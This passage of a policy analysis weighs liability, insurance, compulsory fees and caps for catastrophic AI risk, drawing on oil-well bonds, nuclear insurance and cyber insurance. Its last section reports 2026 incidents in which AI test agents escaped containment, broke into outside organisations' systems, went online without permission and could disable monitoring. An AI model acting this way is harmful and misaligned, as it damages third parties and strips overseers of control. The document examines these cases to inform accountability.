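Under Weil's plan, each side would bring experts to court and could probably find a well-qualified one who supported its figure. Jurors may also start with very different estimates. Before a public event at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That is ten times the researchers' median, though people worried about AI were probably more likely to attend.

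Weil calls the difficulty of estimating the risk "formidable", but replies that regulators need an estimate too, as does anyone deciding on subsidies or even charitable spending on AI safety. A jury estimating the risk has at least seen how the system failed.

To see how much the jury might learn from an accident, suppose nine in ten systems of a certain type are fairly safe, with a 1% chance of causing an accident like the one in the clinical trial and a 0.002% chance of causing a catastrophe. The other one in ten is dangerous, with a 20% chance of the accident and a 2% chance of the catastrophe. Before release nobody can tell them apart, so the best estimate of the risk of catastrophe is 0.2% for any of them. After a system causes the accident, there is a 69% chance that it is a dangerous one, and the best estimate rises to 1.4%.

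But Weil's charge depends on the risk as it looked before release, which is still 0.2%. The jury could use the accident to work out what better testing would have found, but it could not charge for everything it had learned, so it would lose part of the advantage.

An insurer only has to estimate what it might pay out while a policy lasts, and it loses its own money if it guesses too low. Forecasters agree more closely about harms that insurers might at least partly cover. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The experts' figure is roughly 4% a year for the whole industry. The public's median was 35%, which suggests that jurors could also underestimate a risk.

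A regulator deciding whether to require a precaution needs a less precise estimate of the risk than a jury setting an award. Suppose a test costs $10 million and would cut the chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. The test is worth requiring if that chance is above 0.01%. A regulator who put the chance at 0.2% and one who put it at 20% would therefore both require the test, while juries with the same beliefs would set awards $198 billion apart. A regulator who put it at 0.002% would not require the test, so regulators still need an estimate.

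Advocates of a cap or ban can use the same reasoning, since they need to judge only that the risk is too high. At $14.2 million per life, a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would cost about $11.4 quadrillion. If a new system was worth $50 billion to its developer and customers, society should forbid it if the chance of such a catastrophe was above about 1 in 230,000. Someone who put the chance at 1 in 1,000 and someone who put it at 1 in 10 could both support forbidding it without settling their disagreement. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, and they need not have agreed on a probability to do so.

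A rough judgement of the risk is less adequate when a ban would mean giving up large benefits. If AI would soon prevent six million deaths a year, a one-year pause would have to cut the chance of losing a tenth of humanity by more than 0.75 percentage points to save more lives than it lost. The panel's median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2030, if progress is rapid, was 1%. A pause would therefore save more lives than it lost if it removed all of that risk, but not if it removed only half. Advocates of a pause mostly believe the risk is far above 1%, so the answer is easy for them, but they still have to persuade people who believe it is lower.

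### Trout's plan to pay experts for honest estimates

Trout would not leave the estimate to juries, and would charge developers before anything went wrong. The government would promise to pay for uninsurable disasters in return for a compulsory fee on every large training run. If the estimated chance of a $1 trillion disaster was 0.2%, the fee would be $2 billion. Developers would owe it even if there had been no near miss or successful lawsuit.

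The government could not pay anyone after human extinction either, so for that risk the indemnity is worthless and the fee is effectively a tax. Trout accepts this and compares the scheme to a Pigouvian tax, which economists recommend to make polluters pay for the harm they do to others.

A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts would give the probabilities in a regular survey. Typically, they would be asked how likely a particular disaster is, within a certain time, from an AI trained with a certain amount of computing power. Developers would have to take part because they know things about their systems that nobody else does. They could report how worried they were without revealing technical secrets.

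Trout would encourage honesty with a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers the question and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns more money if it is more common than the experts predicted.

Suppose experts predict, on average, that 25% of them will say the risk from some system is above 1%, but 40% do. Everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus. Those who gave the other answer, which was less common than predicted (60% instead of 75%), earn no bonus or even lose money. An expert who privately believes that the risk is high will tend to think that more people share this belief than the others expect, so she will expect to earn the most by answering honestly. The method suits questions about extinction because nobody ever has to find out the true risk.

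Developers would still want to understate the risk to reduce their fees. Trout suggests much larger bonuses, or ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Most respondents would be independent experts, and the government would fine developers that colluded and reward people who reported them. But a developer whose answers affected only its rivals' fees might exaggerate the risk to raise those fees.

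The method can show what experts believe, but those beliefs may still be wrong. The government would also have to choose how to word the questions, and two reasonable wordings might lead to fees that differed a thousandfold.

Trout criticises the fees American nuclear plants paid for a similar indemnity because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to take other precautions. Trout's own fee would depend on "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for how efficiently the developer used it. Unless the survey also asked about precautions, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one with the same effective compute.

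Trout would spend some of the money on safety research, using a formula that rewards projects with many supporters. The formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. If five developers each gave a project $1 million, it would receive $25 million, whereas a project given $5 million by one developer would receive only that $5 million. This would help pay for the shared research that Weil leaves to subsidies.

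### When a limit works better than a price

Weil's damages and Trout's fee both put a price on risk, whereas a cap limits the activity directly. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). He assumed that firms know how much an activity is worth to them and the government does not. Firms may therefore do more of the activity than the government expected if it charges a price, or have to give up activity worth more than the harm it would have done if the government sets a limit.

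Suppose the government expects developers to value the year's first giant training run at $12 billion, the second at $11 billion, and so on, with the value falling by $1 billion each time. It charges $2.5 billion per run and expects ten runs. But each run is worth $2 billion more than the government thought, so developers carry out twelve. The two extra runs are together worth $7 billion.

If every run does $2.5 billion of expected harm, the price has worked well. The two runs beyond ten do $5 billion of harm but are worth $7 billion, so a limit of ten would have cost society $2 billion. If instead the first ten runs do $1 billion of harm each and any further run does $50 billion, the two extra runs do $100 billion of harm, and a limit of ten would have saved society $93 billion.

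Weitzman's general result, rewritten for a harmful activity, is that a price is better than a limit by

σ²(b − d) ÷ 2b².

Here b is how quickly the value of one more unit falls as firms do more, d is how quickly the harm from one more unit rises, and σ² measures how uncertain the government is about the value. A limit is better than a charge when d is larger than b, and the choice matters more when σ² is larger.

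Many advocates of a pause believe that the harm from AI would rise very steeply, because people would lose control of it beyond some level of ability. But nobody knows where that level is. If it is equally likely to lie at any of the next 100 training runs, each run adds the same 1% chance of disaster and so the same expected harm, and Weitzman's model favours a price over a limit. The case for a limit is strong only if someone has a fair idea of where the danger begins.

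Uncertainty about the harm does not favour a cap over a charge either, as long as that uncertainty is unrelated to what the activity is worth. A government that underestimates the harm will set its charge too low or its cap too high, and in the model both mistakes are equally harmful. This undercuts the claim that a cap requires less knowledge than a charge, at least when the government is choosing the best level for the cap rather than deciding whether to allow the activity at all.

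Weitzman's model fits AI badly in other ways that strengthen the case for a limit. It assumes that firms respond to the price, but a developer may be unable to pay damages, and one that expects to gain trillions of dollars may pay almost any fee and carry on. A government that sets a price too low can normally raise it the following year, but it could not do so after an extinction.

The model also assumes that the government can measure what it is limiting, but a fixed cap on computing power loosens as training becomes more efficient. Trout's efficiency adjustment could correct a cap as well as a fee, if officials could estimate it.

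Weitzman compared a limit with a single price for every unit. Strict liability instead charges for the harm itself, so a developer that could pay would face a much larger bill for a run that caused $50 billion of damage than for one that caused $1 billion. Even in the steep example, that developer would stop at ten runs if it knew where the danger began. A developer that could not pay, or did not know where the danger began, might do more runs, and a limit would then be safer.

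## What insurance and bonding rules did in oil drilling, nuclear power and cybersecurity

Damages, fees and insurance premiums can make AI safer only if companies take more care when a possible disaster would cost them more. Trout doubts that the people who run OpenAI and xAI would take more care, and Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would set premiums that reward it. Nobody can test these doubts on an AI catastrophe, but Texas has made all its oil drillers post bonds since 2002, nuclear power stations have had to carry insurance since 1957, and businesses have bought cover against cyberattacks for more than two decades.

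### Texas and its orphan wells

When a well stops producing oil or gas, its owner is supposed to plug it, because an open well can pollute groundwater and leak methane. Plugging earns no money, and an owner with few assets at stake can close the company and leave the state responsible for the "orphan" well.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied a June 2001 Texas law that required every driller to hold a bond, under which an outside company promises to pay up to a set sum if the driller does not. Insurers based the price on a driller's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). The law made it harder for a driller to operate if it planned to abandon its wells, because it first had to find a company willing to guarantee payment.

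Many Texas drillers were small enough that they could have avoided paying for damage they caused. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* covers 8,235 producers active between 1996 and 2002. A fifth of them took in less than $27,000 a year, and three-fifths took in less than $251,000.

Each company had to get its bond when it next renewed its yearly licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, had already assigned the renewal months, so no company could pick a late one. During that year, Boomhower could therefore compare companies that already had bonds with similar companies that did not need them yet. Boomhower also compared Texas with Louisiana to rule out other changes across the whole industry.

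Many of the smallest companies left the business that year, while the largest hardly reacted. The table gives the share of companies already producing before 1997 that left in each year, counted from March to February.

| Size of company | 2001 | 2002 (rule takes effect) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
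| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Using the Louisiana comparison, Boomhower estimates that the rule raised the share of companies leaving by 7.5 percentage points. Among those that stayed, output from the smallest four-fifths fell by about 5% when they got their bonds, with no such drop at licence renewals in the years before and after. Small companies also sold many of their drilling sites. Larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the production, but some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower thinks that production may have been doing more harm than good.

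Pollution fell too. Companies leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month before the rule and about three a month after it. Violations of the rules on water protection and idle wells fell by about a quarter, with little change among the large drillers. Blowouts, in which a well goes out of control, fell by 69% relative to the number of drilling rigs, or by 51% in the comparison with Louisiana. The blowout figures are the weakest of these results because half the records lacked a permit number linking them to a driller. Boomhower could therefore only count blowouts for the whole state and can't show that small companies accounted for the drop.

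Boomhower estimates the harm from one orphan well at about $120,000, mostly from the risk to drinking water, and warns that the estimate depends on many strong assumptions. At that rate, 13 fewer orphan wells a month would avoid about $19 million in harm a year.

Despite the bonds, 31 oil companies went bankrupt in Texas in a single year during the pandemic and left a wave of abandoned wells, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift*. The article also reports that the size of a company's bond depends on how many wells it has. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000. A company with 100 wells would therefore owe at least $2 million, and the state would have to pay whatever its bond didn't cover.

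Owners can also sell a well before they have to pay to plug it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas, California, Colorado and Pennsylvania from 1992 to 2023 and found that low-revenue wells changed hands especially often and tended to go to companies with less revenue. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. Some of these sales make sense, because a small company with lower costs can keep a low-revenue well running for longer, but many buyers apparently did not expect to pay for the plugging.

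The Texas study is strong evidence that companies too poor to pay for their accidents either take more care or leave the business when someone richer has to guarantee their obligations. AI start-ups, like the small drillers, have little that a court could seize. But bond sellers in Texas had years of records on thousands of drillers, and everyone knew how to plug a well. AI has few developers, hardly any loss history and no agreed way to make a powerful system safe. The possible harm is also far larger, since a million deaths would cost more than 100 million times as much as an orphan well.

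### Passing the danger to a company with no money

In 1973 Allied Chemical outsourced production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and its fumes sometimes stopped the traffic outside. Both companies illegally discharged Kepone into the James River. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the company was worth $32.

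Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, use this story to show how companies may respond to greater liability. If a large company can hand its most dangerous work to a small one, tougher liability might shift the danger to the companies least able to pay for the damage.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for evidence of companies avoiding liability in the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when courts and legislatures were changing the liability rules. They concentrated on diseases that appear long after exposure, which give a company years to move its assets out of claimants' reach. Using regression analysis, they found that small companies entered dangerous industries at a noticeably higher rate than trends elsewhere would suggest. They concluded that the wish to avoid liability had caused "roughly a 20 percent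 increase" in the number of small corporations.

The increase in small companies is better established than the motive for it. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, note that Ringleb and Wiggins did not report how many of the new companies were subsidiaries of larger ones. Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, shows that small companies could multiply even if every company could pay its damages in full. The increase would be a sign that liability is working if the harm a factory does rises faster than its output, because higher liability may then make it cheaper for each factory to produce less, which leaves room for new factories to open.

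Ringleb and Wiggins concluded from their results that lawsuits may be a poor way to control dangerous industries. But Hansmann and Kraakman argue that the results are just as good a reason to change the rule that protects shareholders from their company's debts. If the owners of Life Sciences had owed the fine personally, they would have had much more reason to keep the plant clean.

The tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. In response, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which in effect removed the limits on liability for spills. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) reports that shippers and oil companies immediately began looking for ways around the law. Shell and Elf Aquitaine said they would carry less oil to the United States in ships they owned or managed. One Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil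 while it was at sea, and so take on the risk of a lawsuit, for at least 10 cents a barrel.

Companies that owned just one ship, and so had little else to lose, held 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991, according to figures the paper cites. Most of those 11 years came before the new law, so the law can't explain much of the rise.

The oil companies also did not act as they had announced in 1990. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found that the major companies carried more of their own crude oil in American waters after the spill than before it, both in total and as a share.

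Brooks explains this with an example. Suppose an oil company has a shipping job worth $100 million if there is no spill, and a spill would do $1 billion of damage. Careful shipping costs $10 million and carries a 1% risk of a spill, while careless shipping costs $2 million and carries a 2% risk. If the company ships the oil itself, it will be careful and can expect to make $79 million. If it hires a shipper with only $500 million in assets, the shipper will be careless, and the two companies together can expect to make $86 million, which is $7 million more. They make more because the shipper can pay for only about half the damage from a spill, and the public bears the rest.

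That changes if a court might make the oil company pay whatever the shipper can't. In the example, hiring the shipper stops being worthwhile once the chance of such a ruling exceeds 70%. If a spill would do $2 billion of damage, the threshold falls to about 57%. Larger damages therefore make it less attractive to pass on the risk, as long as courts can hold the company that did so liable.

Alberini and Austin tested whether strict liability reduces pollution overall, using reports of toxic spills between 1987 and 1995. Over that period, the number of states with strict liability for cleaning up contaminated sites rose from 27 to 40. They found that strict liability reduced the severity of spills, but only after they accounted for states with serious spills being more likely to adopt it. Before that adjustment, they had found no benefit. They also found signs that companies were leaving riskier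 work to small firms that had less to fear from a lawsuit. The published version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* adds that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown.

AI developers could do what Allied Chemical did and have a start-up or a thinly funded subsidiary train or release their riskiest systems. As with the diseases that Ringleb and Wiggins studied, the harm may come years later, for instance if someone uses a stolen model. But training the most capable models costs so much that a company with almost no assets could not do it alone, so a rich investor or customer would usually be involved. Whether a court could make that investor or customer pay would matter as much as the size of the damages.

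### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because power companies and their suppliers were reluctant to build reactors if one accident could ruin them. The Act provides two layers of cover. Each plant's operator buys private liability insurance, set at $500 million per site since 2024. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the two layers total roughly $16 billion.

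Nuclear operators owe nothing above the $16 billion limit, and Congress would have to decide whether taxpayers should pay the rest. At $14.2 million per life, $16 billion would cover about 1,100 deaths. In a serious accident, the operator's liability is also strict and exclusive, meaning that the operator is liable even if it wasn't negligent, and no one else is liable. Trout proposes similar liability for AI developers.

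The system has faced one serious test, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, including living expenses for families who had left the area. This was well within the first layer of cover, so the other operators did not have to contribute.

The owner lost far more from the accident itself than from victims' claims, because it lost the reactor and the clean-up cost about $1 billion. A nuclear operator therefore has a strong reason to prevent a meltdown even without liability. An AI developer may not have a similar reason to prevent a catastrophe, because a model that helps to cause a pandemic would not damage the developer's own data centres.

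American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that supplies the liability cover, has no competitors in that business. It regularly sends specialist engineers to inspect plants and gives the operators its reports and recommendations. There have been too few accidents to set premiums from past claims, so it has to work out how an accident might happen.

The industry also supervises itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which operators set up after Three Mile Island to inspect plants and spread good practice. A mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to the institute. Trout cites research that found the institute very effective. When one power company ignored its warnings, the institute took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. The company's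 chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

Trout regards all this as a success for insurance and thinks insurers might currently supervise AI better than public agencies could, but does not think they could replace regulation. Insurers have their own money at stake, and agencies are underfunded. Nuclear operators must buy liability cover and have only one insurer to buy it from, so that insurer can be strict without losing customers.

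It is hard to tell how much of the nuclear industry's safety came from insurance and how much from licensing, because every commercial reactor needs both. There are no uninsured plants to compare with the rest, whereas Boomhower could use drillers that had not yet needed a bond as a comparison group. Operators had been carrying compulsory insurance for 22 years when Three Mile Island melted down, and the institute that Trout praises came afterwards. Trout credits the success of the industry's self-regulation partly to the constant threat of government action, along with peer pressure and a shared fear of losing the public's trust. The institute's warnings carried more weight because the commission could shut the plant.

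The second layer seems to give operators a weaker financial incentive by comparison. If each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that used up all the cover, an operator would expect to pay about $1.6 million a year per reactor for other operators' accidents. That might pay for some inspectors, but an operator would not redesign a plant to avoid that expense alone.

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, little loss history and a worst case far beyond what insurers can cover, and one company's accident could damage the reputation of all the others. Nuclear engineers understood how a reactor could melt down, and a federal agency could refuse a licence, but AI has neither advantage in the United States.

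### Cyber insurance

Insurers could have done for computer security what they do for nuclear plants, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that they largely failed. One reason was that insurers didn't know about many attacks, because state laws required companies to report thefts of personal data but not most other attacks, and companies that feared lawsuits or bad publicity kept quiet. The first cyber policies therefore covered little except data breaches.

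When cyber insurers began to cover more, attackers changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020 insurers received a surge of claims over ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment to release them. Insurers had not expected these claims, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums only after losing money on them.

Cyber insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires, which often missed technical details. For example, a company that asks staff for a second proof of identity only when they log in from home might tick the same box as a company that always asks. Insurers would have learned more from inspections, but customers and brokers disliked intrusive checks, and an insurer that insisted on them risked losing business to one that did not.

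Cyber insurers also did not know which precautions worked best. Their claims files did not always record what protection a customer had when it was attacked. The lawyers insurers supplied to manage investigations sometimes preferred not to write this down, in case it came out in a lawsuit. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers helped customers limit their liability without making attacks much less likely.

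Still, many cyber insurers require customers to use encryption, firewalls and a second proof of identity, and some of those customers would presumably not have used them otherwise. A history of what insurers did also can't show how secure the same companies would have been without insurance, though a comparison like Boomhower's might.

Trout's theory suggests another reason to be cautious about applying this failure to AI. Trout expects insurance to reduce harm most where a company's accidents hurt bystanders and the company faces little market penalty for them. A business that loses its files to ransomware suffers immediately, so it already has a reason to protect itself, and an insurer can add less than it could for a company whose AI mainly endangers other people.

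The two sides also disagree about what to do. If competition caused the trouble with cyber insurance, a single specialised insurer like the one Trout proposes for AI could insist on inspections, as American Nuclear Insurers does. But a single insurer would have the same trouble if the cause was that nobody had good data or knew which precautions worked. Congress passed a law in 2022 to make operators of critical infrastructure report cyberattacks, and Schwarcz and Wolff argue that such reporting could have begun twenty years earlier if regulators had not left the job to insurers.

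AI shares most of the problems that cyber insurers could not overcome. Companies can legally leave many incidents unreported, attackers adapt, experts disagree about which precautions work, and a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. The main difference is that cyber insurers must assess a great many businesses, while an insurer of frontier AI developers would have only a handful of clients and could afford to send engineers to each, though the engineers would still have to know what to look for.

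## How governments and courts responded to the AI break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' computer systems during testing. This gave courts and governments real AI cases to consider, rather than analogies with oil wells and nuclear plants. The break-ins injured nobody, and the companies could easily have paid for the damage. According to Shavell's theory, liability should work well for harms like these if the victims sue.

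### What the companies disclosed

Most of the dates and damage in the table come from the developers' own accounts, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Hugging Face's statement of its loss appears in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The Google figures come from Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026).

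| Developer | When agents got in | When the developer told the public | Most serious damage reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | 21 July | Access to five customer datasets at Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | From April | 30 July | Access to several hundred rows of one organisation's data |
| Google | May | September | Access to three companies' systems, reportedly without taking anything |

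OpenAI had earlier warnings. One of its teams noticed in late May that an agent had gone online without permission, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not understand what was happening. A monitoring tool also raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents got into Hugging Face's servers two weeks later.

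Accounts differ about how OpenAI found out about the attack. OpenAI says it made the connection through its own investigation on 20 July and then notified Hugging Face. But *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The difference could matter in court because it bears on how well OpenAI was monitoring its agents.

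Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI's announcement. Within a day it found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. Three days later it notified the affected organisations, except one that it had still not reached by 30 July. The other two had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic later found a fourth case. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same outside firm, Irregular, had set up the tests in all four cases. Irregular also ran the Google test. Anthropic attributed the first three cases to a misunderstanding with Irregular, so a victim who sued might have to argue about which company was to blame.

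More cases came out during the autumn. OpenAI's agents had leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and entered an Australian government health portal, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases on outside websites, including some run by American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

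### Who sued, and for what

Hugging Face had the strongest claim, but its chief executive said it would not sue. By then, OpenAI had given Hugging Face special access to its models for security work (OpenAI, 2026), and the chief executive had publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. A lawsuit might not have been worth much anyway. A loss of $5 million in staff time and repairs, for example, would equal less than an hour of OpenAI's revenue.

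Other victims also had reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic left the organisations' names out of its October report, partly because they asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A public lawsuit could expose the same weaknesses.

A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed the first private lawsuit on 29 September. LASST says OpenAI's practices forced it to divert work and resources to responding to the incident (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access, and its founder hopes the order will make the whole industry change how it develops AI. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

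LASST's case relies on a California law that took effect in January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a company that developed or used an AI can no longer defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This addresses part of Weil's worry that nobody would be liable for what an agent does, but the plaintiff still has to prove that the company did something wrong.

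LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which covers people who "knowingly" access a system without permission. LASST therefore alleges that OpenAI's staff either knew what the agents were doing or deliberately avoided finding out. The June alarm provides only limited support for this allegation, because it came two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

State attorneys general can act before a victim sues. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and 14 other states asked OpenAI to stop the tests until it could show it could run them responsibly. Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In September, Florida asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

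California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights the whole community shares. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". In his announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta complains that the public has to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments, a cost that economists would call an externality.

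OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit "appears to single out" one company over a problem that every major developer has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI told the state's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, or about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue. If it counted each person OpenAI misled, and there were a million of them, the penalty would be $5 billion. The state is also seeking any profits OpenAI made from the violations, but OpenAI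 still spends more than it earns.

Neither lawsuit had led to a reported ruling, settlement or penalty by early December. Both seek court orders controlling OpenAI's future conduct, and neither seeks damages for Hugging Face. This makes them closer to regulation than to the liability Weil and Bessent have in mind. A judge who granted such an order would have to decide, without a regulator's staff, what safe testing requires, and the order would bind only OpenAI.

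The investigation has still produced information the public did not have. The state says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents. But Bonta also built his case partly on what OpenAI had published, including its October finding that agents inside the company could disable monitoring. Other developers' lawyers have presumably noticed this, and Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that companies will investigate less if their findings can be used against them. According to the state, OpenAI answered the subpoena mostly with public information and redacted documents.

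### Washington and Brussels

The Trump administration preferred liability to new safety rules. In September Bessent said the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI companies and called the Hugging Face break-in the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" (Pringle (2026), *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff*).

The dispute mixed up two kinds of exemption. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver of antitrust law so that developers could discuss safety standards together. That would not stop a victim from suing, and both Weil and Friedman would consider something similar while making developers more liable. But OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from liability for harms such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people (Wright 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary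 Tells Lawmakers*). At $14.2 million per life, 100 deaths come to $1.42 billion. OpenAI could probably pay that, so the bill would have weakened liability's deterrent effect in cases where it can still work.

Bessent's refusal keeps existing law in place, but it is unclear how much that law requires. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, quoted by Eastland, says it is unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility.

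On 9 October the administration's new AI task force told companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and threatened unspecified consequences for delay. The main problem at Anthropic was slow detection. The company notified the first three organisations, or tried to, within three days of finding the break-ins, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. Even a strict disclosure deadline would not have solved that problem, and a rule requiring developers to monitor tests as they happened would have done more.

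Both companies have promised closer monitoring even without such a rule. In August OpenAI also said it would isolate its test systems better and restrict their internet access, and in July Anthropic promised to check its outside testing partners more rigorously.

A company owes no fine for breaking a voluntary promise, but it may still be sued. California argues that OpenAI deceived the public by promising more safety than it delivered, and a state could make the same argument if a developer broke one of these newer promises. The threat of such lawsuits might lead developers to keep their promises or to make vaguer ones.

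The European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It could fine a company with $50 billion in annual revenue up to $1.5 billion for breaking the AI Act, far more than California could collect by penalizing each incident separately.

### The rival bills in Congress

Anthropic is lobbying for a bill that would let the government block a model's release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. An evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine the developer and its models. The developer could pay the evaluator as long as the money did not affect the evaluator's independence, which is close to the arrangement Weil criticises. Anthropic calls its proposals "sensible policies" that it has advocated since June.

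The power to block a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and it escaped during a test of how well it could hack. Regulators want developers to run such tests before release, so a law that requires more testing must also make it safe. An evaluator inspecting OpenAI itself might have noticed the weak containment, but only if the inspection covered research as well as products.

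The thresholds are high for cyberattacks. The worm that froze the tills of 200,000 shops did $400 million of damage, so a model that could do nothing worse would stay on sale. California's SB 53 uses the same thresholds, 50 people and $1 billion, to define a catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks OpenAI probably did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in under that law, which may be why California's lawsuit relies on general laws about unfair competition and public nuisance.

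A House Democrat's October draft would instead make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. If it removed the need to prove carelessness, as Trahan's proposal for strict liability would, a victim of the OpenAI break-in would not have to establish who saw which warning in June. But Hugging Face did not want to sue, and easier lawsuits would not help a victim who never noticed the break-in.

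On the day the House draft appeared, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own plan for catastrophic risks. Congress could pass both bills, since one concerns releases and the other compensation. They would conflict only if a developer that passed its evaluation also gained protection from lawsuits.

### Small losses and large ones

The victims' decision not to sue is weak evidence about whether people would sue after a disaster. Hugging Face lost little and had a business relationship to protect. The families of 10,000 dead people would have far more reason to go to court. The break-ins also can't show whether fear of bankruptcy makes developers careful, because none of the losses came close to bankrupting anyone.

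The companies changed their practices before the first lawsuit, which came a month after OpenAI's August report. Anthropic had paused its cybersecurity tests in July, and by 26 August OpenAI had locked away the prototype, delayed some of its training and begun tightening its test systems. Bad publicity may explain most of these changes, though the companies could also have been trying to avoid lawsuits they expected.

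The break-ins also did not test binding regulation, because no federal rule required OpenAI to contain its agents, and the European Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and has admitted to more than 80 losses of control, so the near misses that Weil's plan needs do happen. But they help the plan only if they lead to damages. If one incident in 80 did, a court would have to award 80 times the harm to give a developer the right incentive.

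Weil could reply that the punitive damages he proposes would have changed the victims' minds. Hugging Face had little to gain under current law, but it might have been less forgiving if a jury could have awarded it $2 billion. But the prospect of a large award would not help a victim that never discovers the break-in, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July did not know about the break-ins until the company told them.
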